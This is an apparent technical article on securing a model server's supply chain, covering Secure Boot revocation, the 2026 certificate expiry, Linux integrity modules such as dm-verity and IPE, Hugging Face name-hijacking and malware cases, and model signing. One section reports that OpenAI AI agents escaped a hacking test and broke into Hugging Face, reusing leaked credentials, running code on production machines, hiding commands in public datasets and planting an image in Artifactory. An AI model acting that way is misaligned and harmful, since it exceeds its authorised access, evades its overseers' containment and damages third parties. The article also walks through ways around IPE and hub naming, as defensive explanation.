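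### Generation numbers

Revocation lists can also run out of storage. In 2020, a flaw called BootHole affected GRUB versions from many distributors. According to Debian's copy of *SBAT.md*, the specification for a newer revocation method, the response added three certificates and 150 digests to dbx. These took up 10 kB of the 32 kB that machines typically have for revocations, so two or three more flaws like BootHole would have filled the space. The digests alone account for about 7 kB, since each entry needs 32 bytes for a SHA-256 digest and 16 to identify who added it.

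Revoking certificates would take fewer entries but block too much, because one of Microsoft's signing certificates generally covers a whole year of boot programs, including drivers stored on add-in cards.

Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT) revokes programs by version. Each signed program carries its component's name and a generation number, both covered by the signature. The shim has a policy that sets the minimum generation for each component. Suppose GRUB is at generation 3 when someone finds a serious flaw. Every distributor releases a fixed GRUB marked 4, the policy's minimum rises to 4, and the shim refuses to load older copies from any distributor. This requires changing one number in the policy, whereas dbx would need a digest for each vulnerable build. If one distributor applies the fix incorrectly, the policy can raise a separate minimum for that distributor's product, so the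 others don't have to release again.

SBAT uses the same idea as Android's rollback index, but with many signers. It relies on them to number their releases honestly and include the fixes that each number requires. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, notes that some updates in 2024 stopped legitimate machines with two operating systems from starting properly.

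A bigger weakness is that the shim enforces the policy, and shims older than version 15.3 don't support it. In 2026 ESET reported finding 11 forgotten shims, version 0.9 or earlier, that still carried valid Microsoft signatures. An attacker could copy one onto any machine that trusted Microsoft's 2011 third-party certificate, and it would load old bootloaders that SBAT had already revoked. Some of these shims trusted nearly a hundred other programs. Microsoft blocked the 11 shims in June 2026 by adding their digests to dbx. The digest list is therefore still needed to block programs that don't check generation numbers. Nobody knows how many such shims remain, since public records of Microsoft's shim approvals begin only in 2017.

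SBAT initially covered only the shim and GRUB. According to its specification, the only way to block a kernel without generation numbers is to revoke the key that signed it, which also blocks every other kernel signed with that key.

### The certificate expiry of 2026

Microsoft issued its original Secure Boot certificates in 2011, and all of them expired in 2026.

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it signs |
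|---|---|---|
| Key-exchange certificate | 24 June 2026 | Changes to db and dbx |
| Third-party certificate | 27 June 2026 | Linux shims, other companies' boot programs and add-in card drivers |
| Windows certificate | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot manager |

Windows machines kept starting after their Secure Boot certificates expired. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) had said they would, and Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported after the October date that they had. ESET explains that expiry does not affect the firmware's signature check. A commenter on Edge's article gives two reasons for not checking dates: an attacker who controls a machine can set its clock, so the check would add little security, and graphics and network cards would stop working when the certificate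 behind their drivers expired.

A machine that has only the old certificates can't install new boot managers signed with the 2023 certificates, or dbx updates signed with the new key-exchange key. Its list of forbidden programs therefore stays the same while attackers find more programs to misuse. The expiry didn't block the old shims either, because their signatures still verify.

Microsoft started installing replacements well before the deadline but didn't finish in time. Windows Latest (2026) reported in July that a "meaningful number" of devices still lacked them and that Microsoft would keep delivering them for months. On Linux, according to the maintainer of the firmware-update service, whom Edge quotes, about 98% of updates to key-exchange keys and 99% of updates to db succeeded. The remaining 1% or 2% is still a lot of machines. The maintainer also said that at least one manufacturer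 had lost its private platform key, so it can't authorise a new key-exchange key in the normal way.

Servers need more attention than laptops. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) relays advice that organisations should themselves plan and test the certificate update on servers. A GPU server that has run without trouble since June may still have an outdated forbidden list, even if it restarts successfully.

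### How far the chain reaches on a model server

For the organisation with the 70-billion-parameter model, the links look like this:

| Link | What checks it | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | The processor, using a fused key hash | Depends on the hardware maker |
| Bootloader | The firmware, using db and dbx | Checked if Secure Boot is on |
| Kernel | The shim and GRUB, using the distributor's certificate | Checked |
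| GPU driver | The kernel, using its keyrings | Checked if the kernel requires signed modules |
| Initramfs and root volume | The bootloader and kernel, using a signed image and root hash | Unchecked on most distributions |
| Container image | The container software, using a signature or digest | Optional |
| Weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template | The loader, if the operator has set this up | Usually outside the chain |
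| Adapters | The loader, if the operator has set this up | Usually outside the chain |

On an ordinary Linux server, the chain stops at the kernel and its modules, but specialised systems extend it further. Microsoft documents a version of Azure Linux that uses signed hashes to protect its main program directory and the layers of container images. In the preview release, however, the module that should block untrusted programs only logged them, and Microsoft has since named a different system to replace this version.

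Even a fully enforced chain of verified boot would normally not cover the weights. Few operators put 140 GB of weights in a container image; the server more often downloads them at start-up or reads them from shared storage. The kernel treats the weights as data, and a system can't require a verified source for every file a program reads, since programs also have to read logs and user input. The inference engine can therefore load an altered model even when Secure Boot is working correctly.

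The operator can extend the chain to the model by storing an anchor for it in the part of the system that the boot process has already verified. For the base model, this anchor could be the digest of its manifest, stored in the container image next to a loader that checks every file before using it. An unbroken series of checks would then run from the hardware to the weights.

If the adapter digests were built into the image, fifty new ones a week would force the operator to build, sign and deploy a new image every week. The operator could instead put the adapter signer's public key in the image, or the public key for a separate signed list of approved digests. A signed list is probably better, because the operator can remove an adapter from it. But the server also has to reject old copies of the list, so a container that starts afresh each time needs durable storage for the latest version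 number, as the Linux policy module does.

A longer chain also inherits the weaknesses of every earlier link. If db contains Microsoft's third-party certificate, an attacker with administrator rights and an old, vulnerable shim that was never revoked could replace the kernel and the loader that checks the weights. An operator who owns the hardware can block old shims by installing its own platform key and allowing only boot images it has signed. The server may still need to trust Microsoft's signature on the drivers for its add-in cards. Microsoft's 2023 certificates make this easier because they include a separate certificate for those drivers, which a server can trust without also trusting third-party bootloaders.

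Few Linux users manage their own keys, judging by the comments on Edge's article. An operator who loses the private platform key will have the same trouble as the manufacturer that lost its own. On a rented server, operators may not be able to manage their own keys, because the cloud provider controls the hardware and firmware that the operator's first check depends on.

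## Operating-system rules that trust files by where they are stored

Verified boot finishes once the server has started, but the server keeps loading programs, drivers and firmware for as long as it runs. A Linux system has thousands of such files, and each update changes many of them, so few administrators want to list every digest. Operating systems can instead accept any file on a volume that nobody can have altered, so the administrator needs only one digest or signature per volume. This works only if the kernel can detect changes to the volume.

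### How dm-verity and fs-verity check data

dm-verity checks a read-only volume using a hash tree, whose digests it packs into blocks of the same size as the data blocks, usually 4 KiB. A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so a 4 KiB block holds 128 digests, and each level of the tree is about 1/128 the size of the one below it.

A volume with 140 GB of weights has about 34.2 million data blocks, and the tree has one leaf digest for each:

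| Level | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 (digests of the weight blocks) | 267,029 |
| 2 (digests of the level 1 blocks) | 2,087 |
| 3 (digests of the level 2 blocks) | 17 |
| 4 (digests of the level 3 blocks) | 1 |

The root hash is the digest of the single block at level 4. The four levels total about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights. The tree can be stored on the same untrusted disk as the data, as long as the kernel gets the root hash from somewhere the attacker can't write to, such as a signed kernel image.

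When a program first reads a block, the kernel may need to compute five hashes to check it against the root, one for the data block and one for the block above it at each of the four levels. The kernel keeps verified digests in memory, and one level 1 block covers 512 KiB of weights, so reading a file from start to finish takes little more than one hash per data block. If a digest doesn't match, the read fails.

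The Linux kernel documentation describes this on-demand checking as a performance advantage, because the kernel doesn't have to read a whole file before using part of it. A model server benefits less than most machines, since the inference engine reads nearly all the weights anyway, but it still avoids a separate pass over 140 GB before loading.

The related fs-verity feature builds the same kind of tree for a single file on an ordinary writable disk. Once an administrator turns it on for a file, nobody can change the file's contents or turn the feature off again. A 4.7 GB weight shard needs about 40 MB of digests. But anyone who can write to the folder can still replace the file. The new file can have its own valid tree, so some other program or rule has to compare the file's fs-verity digest with an approved value. This digest differs from the SHA-256 value on a download page because fs-verity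 hashes the root of the tree together with details such as the file's length, so the operator needs a second list of digests.

### Disks that return different data on a second read

Hashing a whole file before use doesn't protect against a disk that an attacker controls. Linux reads a program from disk in small pieces as the program needs them, and it may drop a piece from memory and read it again later. The Linux kernel documentation describes an attack in which the disk returns the correct file while the kernel is hashing it and malicious data afterwards. dm-verity prevents this attack by checking each block every time the kernel reads it from the disk.

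This attack requires control of the disk's firmware or of the service that provides the disk. That is unlikely on most office computers, but rented GPU servers often use network storage that another company runs. Weights are also exposed because many inference engines map weight files into memory and let the kernel fetch the contents as needed. A loader that hashes and uses the same copy in memory avoids the problem without dm-verity.

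### LoadPin, IPE and IMA appraisal

A dm-verity volume can't be altered without detection, but dm-verity doesn't stop anyone from running a program stored elsewhere. Several Linux security modules can refuse files based on their origin.

LoadPin is the simplest of these rules. It records which filesystem the kernel's first module, firmware file or similar file came from, then refuses such files from any other filesystem. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LoadPin*, this lets a system with a verified disk restrict modules and firmware without signing each one. A build option also allows files from other dm-verity volumes if their root hashes are on a list, which must be stored on the first filesystem. LoadPin does not restrict ordinary programs.

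LoadPin relies on the pinned filesystem being read-only. If that filesystem is writable, an attacker can add a malicious module to it, and the kernel also provides a switch to turn pinning off. LoadPin pins the filesystem that the first driver loads from, so if that is the initramfs, the kernel will refuse a GPU driver on the root volume. Administrators can exempt some file types, for example to let the kernel check modules by signature while LoadPin handles firmware.

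Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), which Microsoft developed, controls both ordinary programs and the files the kernel loads. An administrator writes rules that allow or deny an operation according to a property of the file. The Linux kernel documentation lists five such properties:

| Property | Which files it matches | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| `boot_verified` | Files from the initramfs | Place |
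| `dmverity_signature` | Files on any dm-verity volume whose root hash has a valid signature | Signer |
| `dmverity_roothash` | Files on the dm-verity volume with a given root hash | Digest pinning for a volume |
| `fsverity_signature` | Files with a valid fs-verity signature | Signer |
| `fsverity_digest` | The file with a given fs-verity digest | Digest pinning for a file |

The first property is meant only for the start-up policy, because the initramfs normally deletes its own files when the system switches to the root volume.

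The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) is older than IPE and works file by file. One part records digests for remote attestation, and another, appraisal, refuses access to files that fail a check. Each file has an expected digest or a signature in an extended attribute, a small labelled value that the filesystem stores with the file. When a program opens a file that the policy covers, the kernel hashes the file and checks the result against the stored digest or signature.

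If the attribute holds a plain digest, the kernel updates it whenever a program changes the file normally, so appraisal catches only changes made while the system was off or by bypassing the kernel. A signature also catches changes made on the running system, because the program that made them doesn't have the private key needed to re-sign the file. A companion feature, the Extended Verification Module (EVM), protects the attributes.

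The modules also differ in their trust anchors. LoadPin trusts the first filesystem. IPE starts with a policy compiled into the kernel and accepts later policies if their signatures chain back to the kernel's trusted keys. IMA uses its own keyring, which normally accepts only keys signed by a key the kernel already trusts.

### Why IPE's authors did not extend IMA

IPE was designed for a locked-down system that would check all its programs and a few critical data files. According to the design notes in the Linux kernel documentation, dm-verity was chosen over the combination of IMA and EVM partly to protect against a hostile disk. It also needs only one signature for a whole volume, while IMA and EVM need two for each file.

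Another reason was that an attacker could tamper with the disk while the system was off. An IMA policy can't require verification of every read, and at the time it relied on security labels stored in the files' attributes to select which reads to check. EVM could detect a changed label, but an attacker with the disk could delete all the attributes, including the label that told the kernel to check the file. A dm-verity tree covers the attributes as well as the contents, so deleting them makes the read fail.

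The developers still needed a way to write the rules. They wanted a signed policy that resists rollback, can revoke files it once allowed, and can be replaced all at once without a reboot. They also wanted a testing mode and a clear record of which policy was in force. IMA didn't meet all of these requirements. The developers decided against adding the missing features to IMA because large changes might break existing users' systems, and because they preferred to keep enforcement separate from IMA's measurements for attestation.

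These arguments come from people defending a new module, and some have weakened. Since 2022, IMA has also been able to check signatures on fs-verity digests, which lets the kernel verify each block when it is read. This removes most of the hostile-disk objection for files that use fs-verity. IPE's own administrator's guide calls the two modules ["functionally very similar"](#) apart from their policies.

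### Trust inherited from an installer

Windows has a rule based on which program wrote a file. An administrator can name a "managed installer", such as the company's software-deployment tool, in the application-control policy. When that tool or a process it starts writes a program file to disk, Windows tags the file and later allows it to run. This is the same idea as the trusted updater in NIST's whitelisting guide.

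The tag records only which program wrote the file, so if someone tricks the deployment tool into installing malware, Windows tags the malware too. The tag can also spread further than the administrator intended. If an installer opens the new application when it finishes, the files that application writes may get tags as well. A dm-verity volume is stricter because someone has to build and sign the complete set of files before any machine accepts it, but the managed installer is much easier to use with software that a company didn't package itself.

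### An IPE policy for the model server

Suppose the organisation with the 70-billion-parameter model puts its inference engine and GPU driver on a signed dm-verity volume and releases a new volume every month. Last month's volume has a serious flaw, but its signature is still valid. The following policy blocks that volume and allows any other signed one:

```
policy_name=Model_Server policy_version=0.0.2
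DEFAULT action=DENY

op=EXECUTE dmverity_roothash=sha256:OLD_ROOT_HASH action=DENY
op=KMODULE dmverity_roothash=sha256:OLD_ROOT_HASH action=DENY
op=FIRMWARE dmverity_roothash=sha256:OLD_ROOT_HASH action=DENY

op=EXECUTE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
op=KMODULE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
op=FIRMWARE dmverity_signature=TRUE action=ALLOW
```

`OLD_ROOT_HASH` stands for the old volume's 64-digit root hash. The kernel reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches:

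- When the server starts the engine from this month's volume, the root hash doesn't match the first rule. The signature is valid, so the fourth rule allows it.
- If an attacker mounts last month's volume and starts the old engine, the first rule blocks it. With the signature rules at the top, the kernel would have allowed it.
- If someone downloads a program to a temporary folder and runs it, no rule matches and the default blocks it.
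- When the kernel loads the GPU driver from this month's volume, the fifth rule allows it. The kernel's separate check of module signatures still applies if it is on.

The policy needs a deny rule for each operation. With only the first rule, the kernel would not run the old engine but could still load the old driver. The default also blocks operations that the policy doesn't mention, such as loading a replacement kernel.

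`dmverity_signature` can only be true or false, so a rule can't require a particular signer. It accepts a volume signed with any key in dm-verity's keyring. If that keyring contains both the Linux distributor's key and the organisation's own, either the distributor or the organisation can supply an engine. fs-verity signatures use a separate keyring, which gives the operator one way to keep two sets of signers apart.

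The operator could instead allow only this month's volume by its root hash. The default would then block last month's volume, so the three deny rules would be unnecessary. The organisation would have to sign and distribute a new policy every month, which seems manageable for one engine volume but would be harder with dozens of containers on different schedules.

### What IPE does not stop

Many inference servers are Python programs, which IPE handles poorly. When someone passes a script to Python, the kernel checks the Python interpreter but treats the script as text for it to read. A trusted copy of Python can therefore run an untrusted script from any disk. The Linux kernel documentation describes a newer flag, `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`, that lets an interpreter request a check before running a script, but the interpreter's developers have to add the request. Weston and Huruli (2025) wrote in *Azure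 Linux with OS Guard* that Microsoft was contributing kernel changes to support these checks in Bash and Python.

Code that a program generates while running is in memory and has no file behind it. All five of IPE's properties are false for such code, so the example policy blocks it. A sample log in the documentation shows a test program's generated code being blocked, with question marks in place of the file's path and device. Some inference engines compile code as they run and could fail under this policy. IPE has no property that would let a policy allow trustworthy generated code and block the rest.

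An attacker with administrator rights may also be able to turn enforcement off by switching IPE to permissive mode, in which it logs violations without blocking them. Unlike replacing the policy, this doesn't require a valid signature. If SELinux (a module that limits what each process may do) is active, the switch requires a special privilege, which SELinux can withhold from most processes. *Towards improving code integrity on Linux*, a talk abstract from the Linux conference SCALE, recommends running IPE and SELinux together on Azure's container servers, partly because SELinux helps protect IPE's policy file.

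Restarting the server gives an attacker another opportunity, because it erases the kernel's record of the policy's version number. An attacker who kept version 0.0.1 of the example, which lacks the three deny rules, could try to load it before the server loads version 0.0.2. The operator can make this much harder by putting the current policy in the signed initramfs, which runs before anything on the root volume. The attacker would then have to start an older signed kernel image, and the operator needs to revoke those images separately.

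The documentation also lists kernel exploits and malicious developers with access to a signing key as threats that IPE doesn't address.

### Checking weights when the engine reads them

None of IPE's seven operations covers an ordinary read. An inference engine can therefore load altered weights from a writable disk without violating the policy, as long as the engine itself came from an approved volume. IPE was originally meant to protect certain data files too. Its design notes in the Linux kernel documentation use a `READ` operation in example rules, but the list of supported operations doesn't include it.

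IMA appraisal can cover reads. The operator could sign each of the 30 weight shards and write a rule that makes the kernel check them when a program opens them. The main drawback is the time spent hashing. If one processor core hashes 2 GB per second, which is plausible for SHA-256 with special instructions, 140 GB takes about 70 seconds, or less if the engine opens several shards at once. The kernel caches the result while the file stays unchanged, so the engine can reopen the file without hashing it again, but a restarted server has to rehash everything. If the machine doesn't have enough free memory for the weights, the engine may also have to read them from the disk again after the check.

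A separate dm-verity volume for the weights avoids the second read and protects against a hostile disk. But the operator still has to make sure the engine reads from that volume. A changed command-line argument could point the engine at another folder, and the kernel wouldn't block the read. Storing the path in a verified configuration file helps only if whoever starts the engine can't override the path.

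With fs-verity, the loader can check the files itself. It opens each shard, requests the fs-verity digest from the kernel and compares it with the digest in a signed manifest. This takes little time because the kernel has already stored the root of the file's hash tree and doesn't reread the shard. The kernel then verifies the data as the engine reads it. The loader must keep using the file it opened instead of reopening the path.

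This last option seems well suited to the 50 weekly adapters, which can stay as separate files on a writable disk. A dm-verity volume would need only one signature a week for all 50, but removing one bad adapter would require building a new volume. The fs-verity option's weak point is the loader, which is often a Python script. IPE can't guarantee that Python runs the approved script, so the operator also has to restrict who can start Python on the server.

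### OS Guard and its replacement

Microsoft has tried to offer these protections to ordinary cloud customers. Azure Linux with OS Guard, its operating system for container servers, uses signed hashes for the program directory and also applies IPE rules inside the containers. A test image that Weston and Huruli announced in August 2025 enforced both IPE and SELinux rules. But in the preview for Azure's Kubernetes service, which customers use to run containers, Microsoft put both in audit mode, where they log violations without blocking them. Microsoft's documentation still described that arrangement in August 2026.

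Microsoft plans to end support for OS Guard on 10 December 2026 and remove the existing system images on 10 March 2027. It tells customers to move to Azure Container Linux, which also has a dm-verity program directory and enforces its SELinux rules by default. Microsoft's *Azure Container Linux (ACL)* (2026), published in November, describes IPE as still only an optional audit mode. The IPE policy would permit programs only from dm-verity volumes with trusted root hashes, but for now the system only records violations.

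In its description of code integrity on Azure's own servers, Microsoft explains that audit mode is weaker because a delay of even a few seconds can let an attacker gain a lasting foothold. It also warns that enforcing a slightly wrong policy can block critical software and cause an outage. Microsoft can accept that risk more easily on machines whose software it controls completely. Weston and Huruli say Microsoft first used IPE for production systems such as Azure Boost, the hardware and software that handle storage and networking for Azure's virtual machines.

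Customers' container servers are more varied. All the containers on a machine share one kernel and therefore one IPE policy, so a rule that suits one team's software can break another's. *Learnings from the Azure Linux Guard Journey at Microsoft Azure* (All Systems Go!, 2025), another conference abstract, lists key management, unchangeable container layers and updates with little downtime among the difficulties. The Linux kernel documentation still recommends IPE mainly for fixed-function devices, where the owner builds and supplies all the software. It also says that ordinary package managers don't work well with IPE, because most Linux packages are signed but the program files inside them aren't.

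A dedicated model server is closer to a fixed-function device than most cloud machines, because it runs one engine and a few supporting programs. Azure Container Linux supports NVIDIA GPUs on x86 machines, so the organisation could run its engine there in audit mode and check the log for scripts, drivers or generated code that a strict policy would block. For IPE to block them, the organisation would currently need to build and maintain its own system image.

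## Repository names and accounts as evidence of origin

A protected volume preserves whatever files someone put on it, so the operator still has to decide where to get them. Usually a server or build script requests a model from a hub by name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. The part before the slash is a user's or organisation's account, and the part after it is the repository that holds the model. An operator who accepts whatever files the hub returns for that name is using the name rule.

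### From a name to a set of files

When a program requests a model from Hugging Face by name, it gets the files in four steps:

1. The program opens an encrypted connection and checks the hub's certificate. This shows that it has reached the real hub, and it stops anyone on the network from changing the files.
2. The hub looks up the account and the repository. If the owner has moved the repository, the hub redirects the program to the new location.
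3. The hub picks the latest version, unless the program asked for a particular one.
4. The hub sends the files.

The certificate is the only cryptographic evidence here, and it contains no information about the model's author. Everything else depends on the hub's records at the time of the request, so two requests for the same name a week apart can return different files from different people.

Account names are unique only among accounts that currently exist. Repository names and display names are weaker evidence of origin. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a duplicated repository keeps the original's name by default under the copier's account, so the name `bloom-560m` alone doesn't show who made the model. An organisation's profile page has a display name, which is different from the account name in repository addresses, according to a forum answer in *How to change your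 username*. An operator should therefore check the account name in the address, though even the right name shows only that someone with access to the account uploaded the files.

### Pinning a commit

Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, which keeps every saved version as a "commit". Git identifies each commit by a hash that covers the contents of all the files in that version, much like the root of a hash tree. Large weight files normally sit outside Git. Git instead stores small pointer files containing the weights' SHA-256 digests, so the commit's identifier covers the weights indirectly.

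Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends giving this identifier along with the model's name. The hub then has much less to decide:

| What the program requests | What the hub still decides |
|---|---|
| A name | Who owns the name and which version is the latest |
| A name and a branch or tag | Who owns the name and which version the label marks |
| A name and a full commit identifier | Whether to deliver the files, if the program recomputes the hashes |
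| A local copy, checked against recorded digests | Nothing |

A repository's owner can delete the tag `v1.0` and create it again on another commit, so a tag, like other names, does not permanently identify one commit.

A commit identifier protects against a dishonest hub only if the program recomputes the hashes after the download. Otherwise, the operator still has to trust the hub to return the right version. The operator should also record the whole identifier, which is usually 40 hexadecimal digits. A 16-digit abbreviation has only 64 bits, which a well-funded attacker might match by trying many variations of a malicious commit. Git normally uses SHA-1, which is weak against collisions, so it is safer to record SHA-256 digests of the files as well.

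Pinning a commit covers only one repository. If a file in that repository refers to another repository by name, the software may fetch the latest version of the other repository. Pinning also delays corrections, such as fixes to a chat template, until someone updates the pin.

If the organisation keeps all 50 adapters in one repository, each weekly retraining produces one new commit identifier, so the operator approves 52 identifiers a year instead of 2,600 separate digests. Withdrawing a single bad adapter then means making a new commit and moving every server to it.

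### Names that change hands

In 2025, Unit 42 described an attack it calls Model Namespace Reuse. After someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name and create a repository with the same name as one of the old models. A program that requests the model by name will then download the new owner's files, because the hub's records now link the name to the new account.

If the original owner deleted the account without transferring its models, users get some warning because their downloads fail until someone takes over the name. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* lets owners change a repository's name and ownership, and the hub then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users get no warning after a transfer. Unit 42 gives the invented example of a dental company that buys another and moves the acquired company's models to its own account. The old account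 is later deleted, but the redirects keep working, so customers have no reason to change their code. Once an attacker registers the old account name and recreates a model there, the hub serves the attacker's model instead of redirecting.

GitHub has a similar weakness. Its *Renaming a repository* warns owners that reusing an old name breaks the redirect. But GitHub does not redirect calls to "actions", the reusable steps in automated builds, after someone renames the repository that contains them. The build fails with an error instead, which is annoying but forces the user to find out where the action went.

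Pinning a commit stops the attack, provided the program checks the hashes, because the new owner can't feasibly produce different files with the old identifier. They could upload the original commit, but then a pinned program would get the original files. Without that commit, the download fails, which could still cause an outage if servers fetch the model each time they start.

### Cloud catalogues that inherited the names

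Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. In Google's Vertex AI, it found several models that Google still listed as verified even though their authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own server. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they gained the permissions of the machine serving the model. They later removed the code from both repositories.

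Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several models whose names others could take over. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to such models, sometimes as the default. A user of these services or projects could load a hijacked model without visiting Hugging Face.

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. That should catch most abandoned names, but one could go undetected for up to a day between scans. If the scan checks only whether the author's account exists, it will also miss a name that someone has already re-registered. Google could avoid both problems by recording a commit identifier when it verifies a model and deploying only that commit.

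Unit 42 also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it describes a fix only by Google. It believed the core problem still threatened anyone who fetches models by name alone.

### The Privacy Filter imitation

An attacker can use a new name instead of an old one if it looks right to users. On 7 May 2026, the AI-security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The repository imitated Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Its description copied OpenAI's almost exactly, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main addition was an instruction to run a program from the repository. The program installed password-stealing software on Windows computers.

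The hub's name lookup worked correctly, giving users the Open-OSS repository they asked for. The users wrongly judged that this account was a proper source for OpenAI's model.

Pinning a commit would have helped very little. Anyone who pinned the malicious version would have kept downloading it. The program also fetched its commands from an outside web page, so the attackers could change what a pinned commit did without altering the repository.

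Before its removal, the repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says both numbers were almost certainly inflated. The evidence about the likes is strong, because all but ten came from accounts that followed one of two naming patterns: 504 used a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 used an adjective, a noun and four digits. HiddenLayer gives no comparable evidence about the downloads, though roughly 13,600 an hour does seem implausible for a new repository from an unknown account. The download figure is therefore not a reliable count of victims, but there may still have been some.

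Some of the suspicious accounts also followed the user `anthfu`, who on 24 April had uploaded six repositories containing a similar malicious program. Several of these repositories had names that suggested well-known models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the Privacy Filter imitation after HiddenLayer reported it.

### What popularity and badges are worth

A high download count shows that programs have requested a repository many times. One automated job can account for thousands of those requests, and people who download a model rarely inspect it. Years of popularity are better evidence, because some users would probably have noticed obvious malware. Even then, the count covers the whole repository, and the latest commit may be an hour old. An operator who relies on a model's long record should pin a version that was available for most of that time.

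A badge is evidence only of what its issuer checked. On Vertex AI, a green tick meant that Google had verified that the model could be deployed. The tick didn't confirm who the author was, and some models kept it even though their authors' accounts no longer existed.

A badge for a verified organisation is more useful, because it links an account to a real company. It could have helped someone tell OpenAI's account from Open-OSS, if they thought to look for it. But it can't show that the company approved a particular file, since an intruder who takes over the account also gets its badge. Many honest publishers of quantised models are individuals or small groups, so a missing badge isn't much evidence of dishonesty.

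### Stolen tokens and the July 2026 intrusion

Programs usually upload to Hugging Face with an access token, a secret string used in place of a password. Anyone who copies a token with write access can publish under the owner's name, and the hub will treat the upload as genuine. After the unauthorised access described in TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, Hugging Face removed tokens that belonged to whole organisations and expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens.

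That system evidently missed some exposed credentials. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test of their hacking ability at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, confirmed that the accounts had write access and shared the credentials with other agents. In May, during unrelated training, agents had used six exposed tokens in requests to create a repository.

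The July agents then went beyond individual accounts and ran code on 41 of the production machines that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. They gained full control of at least one production server. They also made a change in a private source-code repository and proposed merging it, but it was never merged or released.

An intruder with full control of a hub's storage and records would be much more dangerous than one with a stolen token. They could change a model without adding a commit to its visible history, or send altered files to one customer and clean files to everyone else. The lack of complaints from other users would then be very weak evidence that the customer's own files were clean.

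There is no sign that this happened in July. By 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with public models. Its later, fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as believing that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their hacking test. That aim gave them no obvious reason to alter public models, but it doesn't rule out that they did.

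OpenAI's narrative of the intrusion doesn't describe any altered models either, but it does describe agents writing to public dataset repositories to pass commands and store stolen data. Whether this counts as tampering with public datasets depends on who owned those repositories. Both companies had far more access than any outsider, but their conclusions about models still rest on the records they recovered. For example, Dubach points out that Hugging Face's finding of no database writes covers only the machines it examined.

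### Checking files without relying on the hub

Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. These steps protect the accounts, but an operator can't use them to determine whether a downloaded model is intact.

An operator who had recorded digests before 9 July could have answered that directly. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the operator would have hashed the 42 files on its servers and compared the results with the recorded digests.

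An operator who first downloaded the model during the intrusion had no earlier list of digests. They could have compared digests with another organisation that downloaded the same commit before July, or with a copy on a different hub, unless that hub had copied it from Hugging Face during the intrusion. A signature from the publisher would be better, if the operator had obtained the publisher's key independently. The repository's history page is weaker evidence, because the hub supplies it and whoever makes a commit can choose its date.

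For important models, Unit 42 recommends scanning and verifying a repository, then copying it to storage the operator controls. The copy keeps working if the original account disappears, and later changes on the hub can't affect it. But the operator's own storage can also be compromised. During the July incident, an agent exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the software OpenAI used to keep local copies of outside packages. Artifactory then stored the agent's container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job downloaded or ran the agent's image. A server that requested the trusted image by name could have received the agent's version, but would have rejected it if it checked the trusted image's digest.

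## Signed model weights and signed records of how they were made

A publisher's signature lets an operator check a model without relying on the hub that delivered it. A release can be 140 GB spread over 42 files, so the publisher needs a way to sign them as one unit. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced a free tool for this in April 2025, developed within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Two months later, the group formalised the tool's signature format as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS).

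### Signing and verifying a release

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model wants to sign it. The process, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and CoSAI describe it, has four steps:

1. The tool hashes each of the 42 files. Several processor cores can share this work.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest, using a fixed order and layout so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
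3. It signs the manifest. Forty-two SHA-256 digests take up only 1,344 bytes, so this step is fast however large the model is.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file, along with the certificate or public key that a verifier will need.

The saved file has three layers, all borrowed from software signing:

```
Sigstore bundle: certificate or public key, and proof of a log entry if there is one
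  DSSE envelope: the signature
    in-toto statement: the file names and digests
```

An in-toto statement is a claim about particular files, written in a standard format. The envelope attaches a signature to the statement, and the bundle adds whatever a verifier needs to check that signature. The signature is in its own file, so the tool works with any model format and leaves the model's files unchanged.

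A single signature over the whole manifest prevents someone from mixing files from different releases. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's chat template and every signature would still verify.

An operator who downloads the release verifies it in three steps:

1. Check that the signer is one the organisation has decided to trust for this model.
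2. Check the signature on the manifest.
3. Hash the files on disk and compare each digest with the manifest.

The first step matters most, because anyone can alter a model and sign the result with their own key. The OMS tool therefore makes the user specify the expected signer or supply a certificate to check against. CoSAI adds that an organisation's policy can include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle, a Python file format that can run code when loaded.

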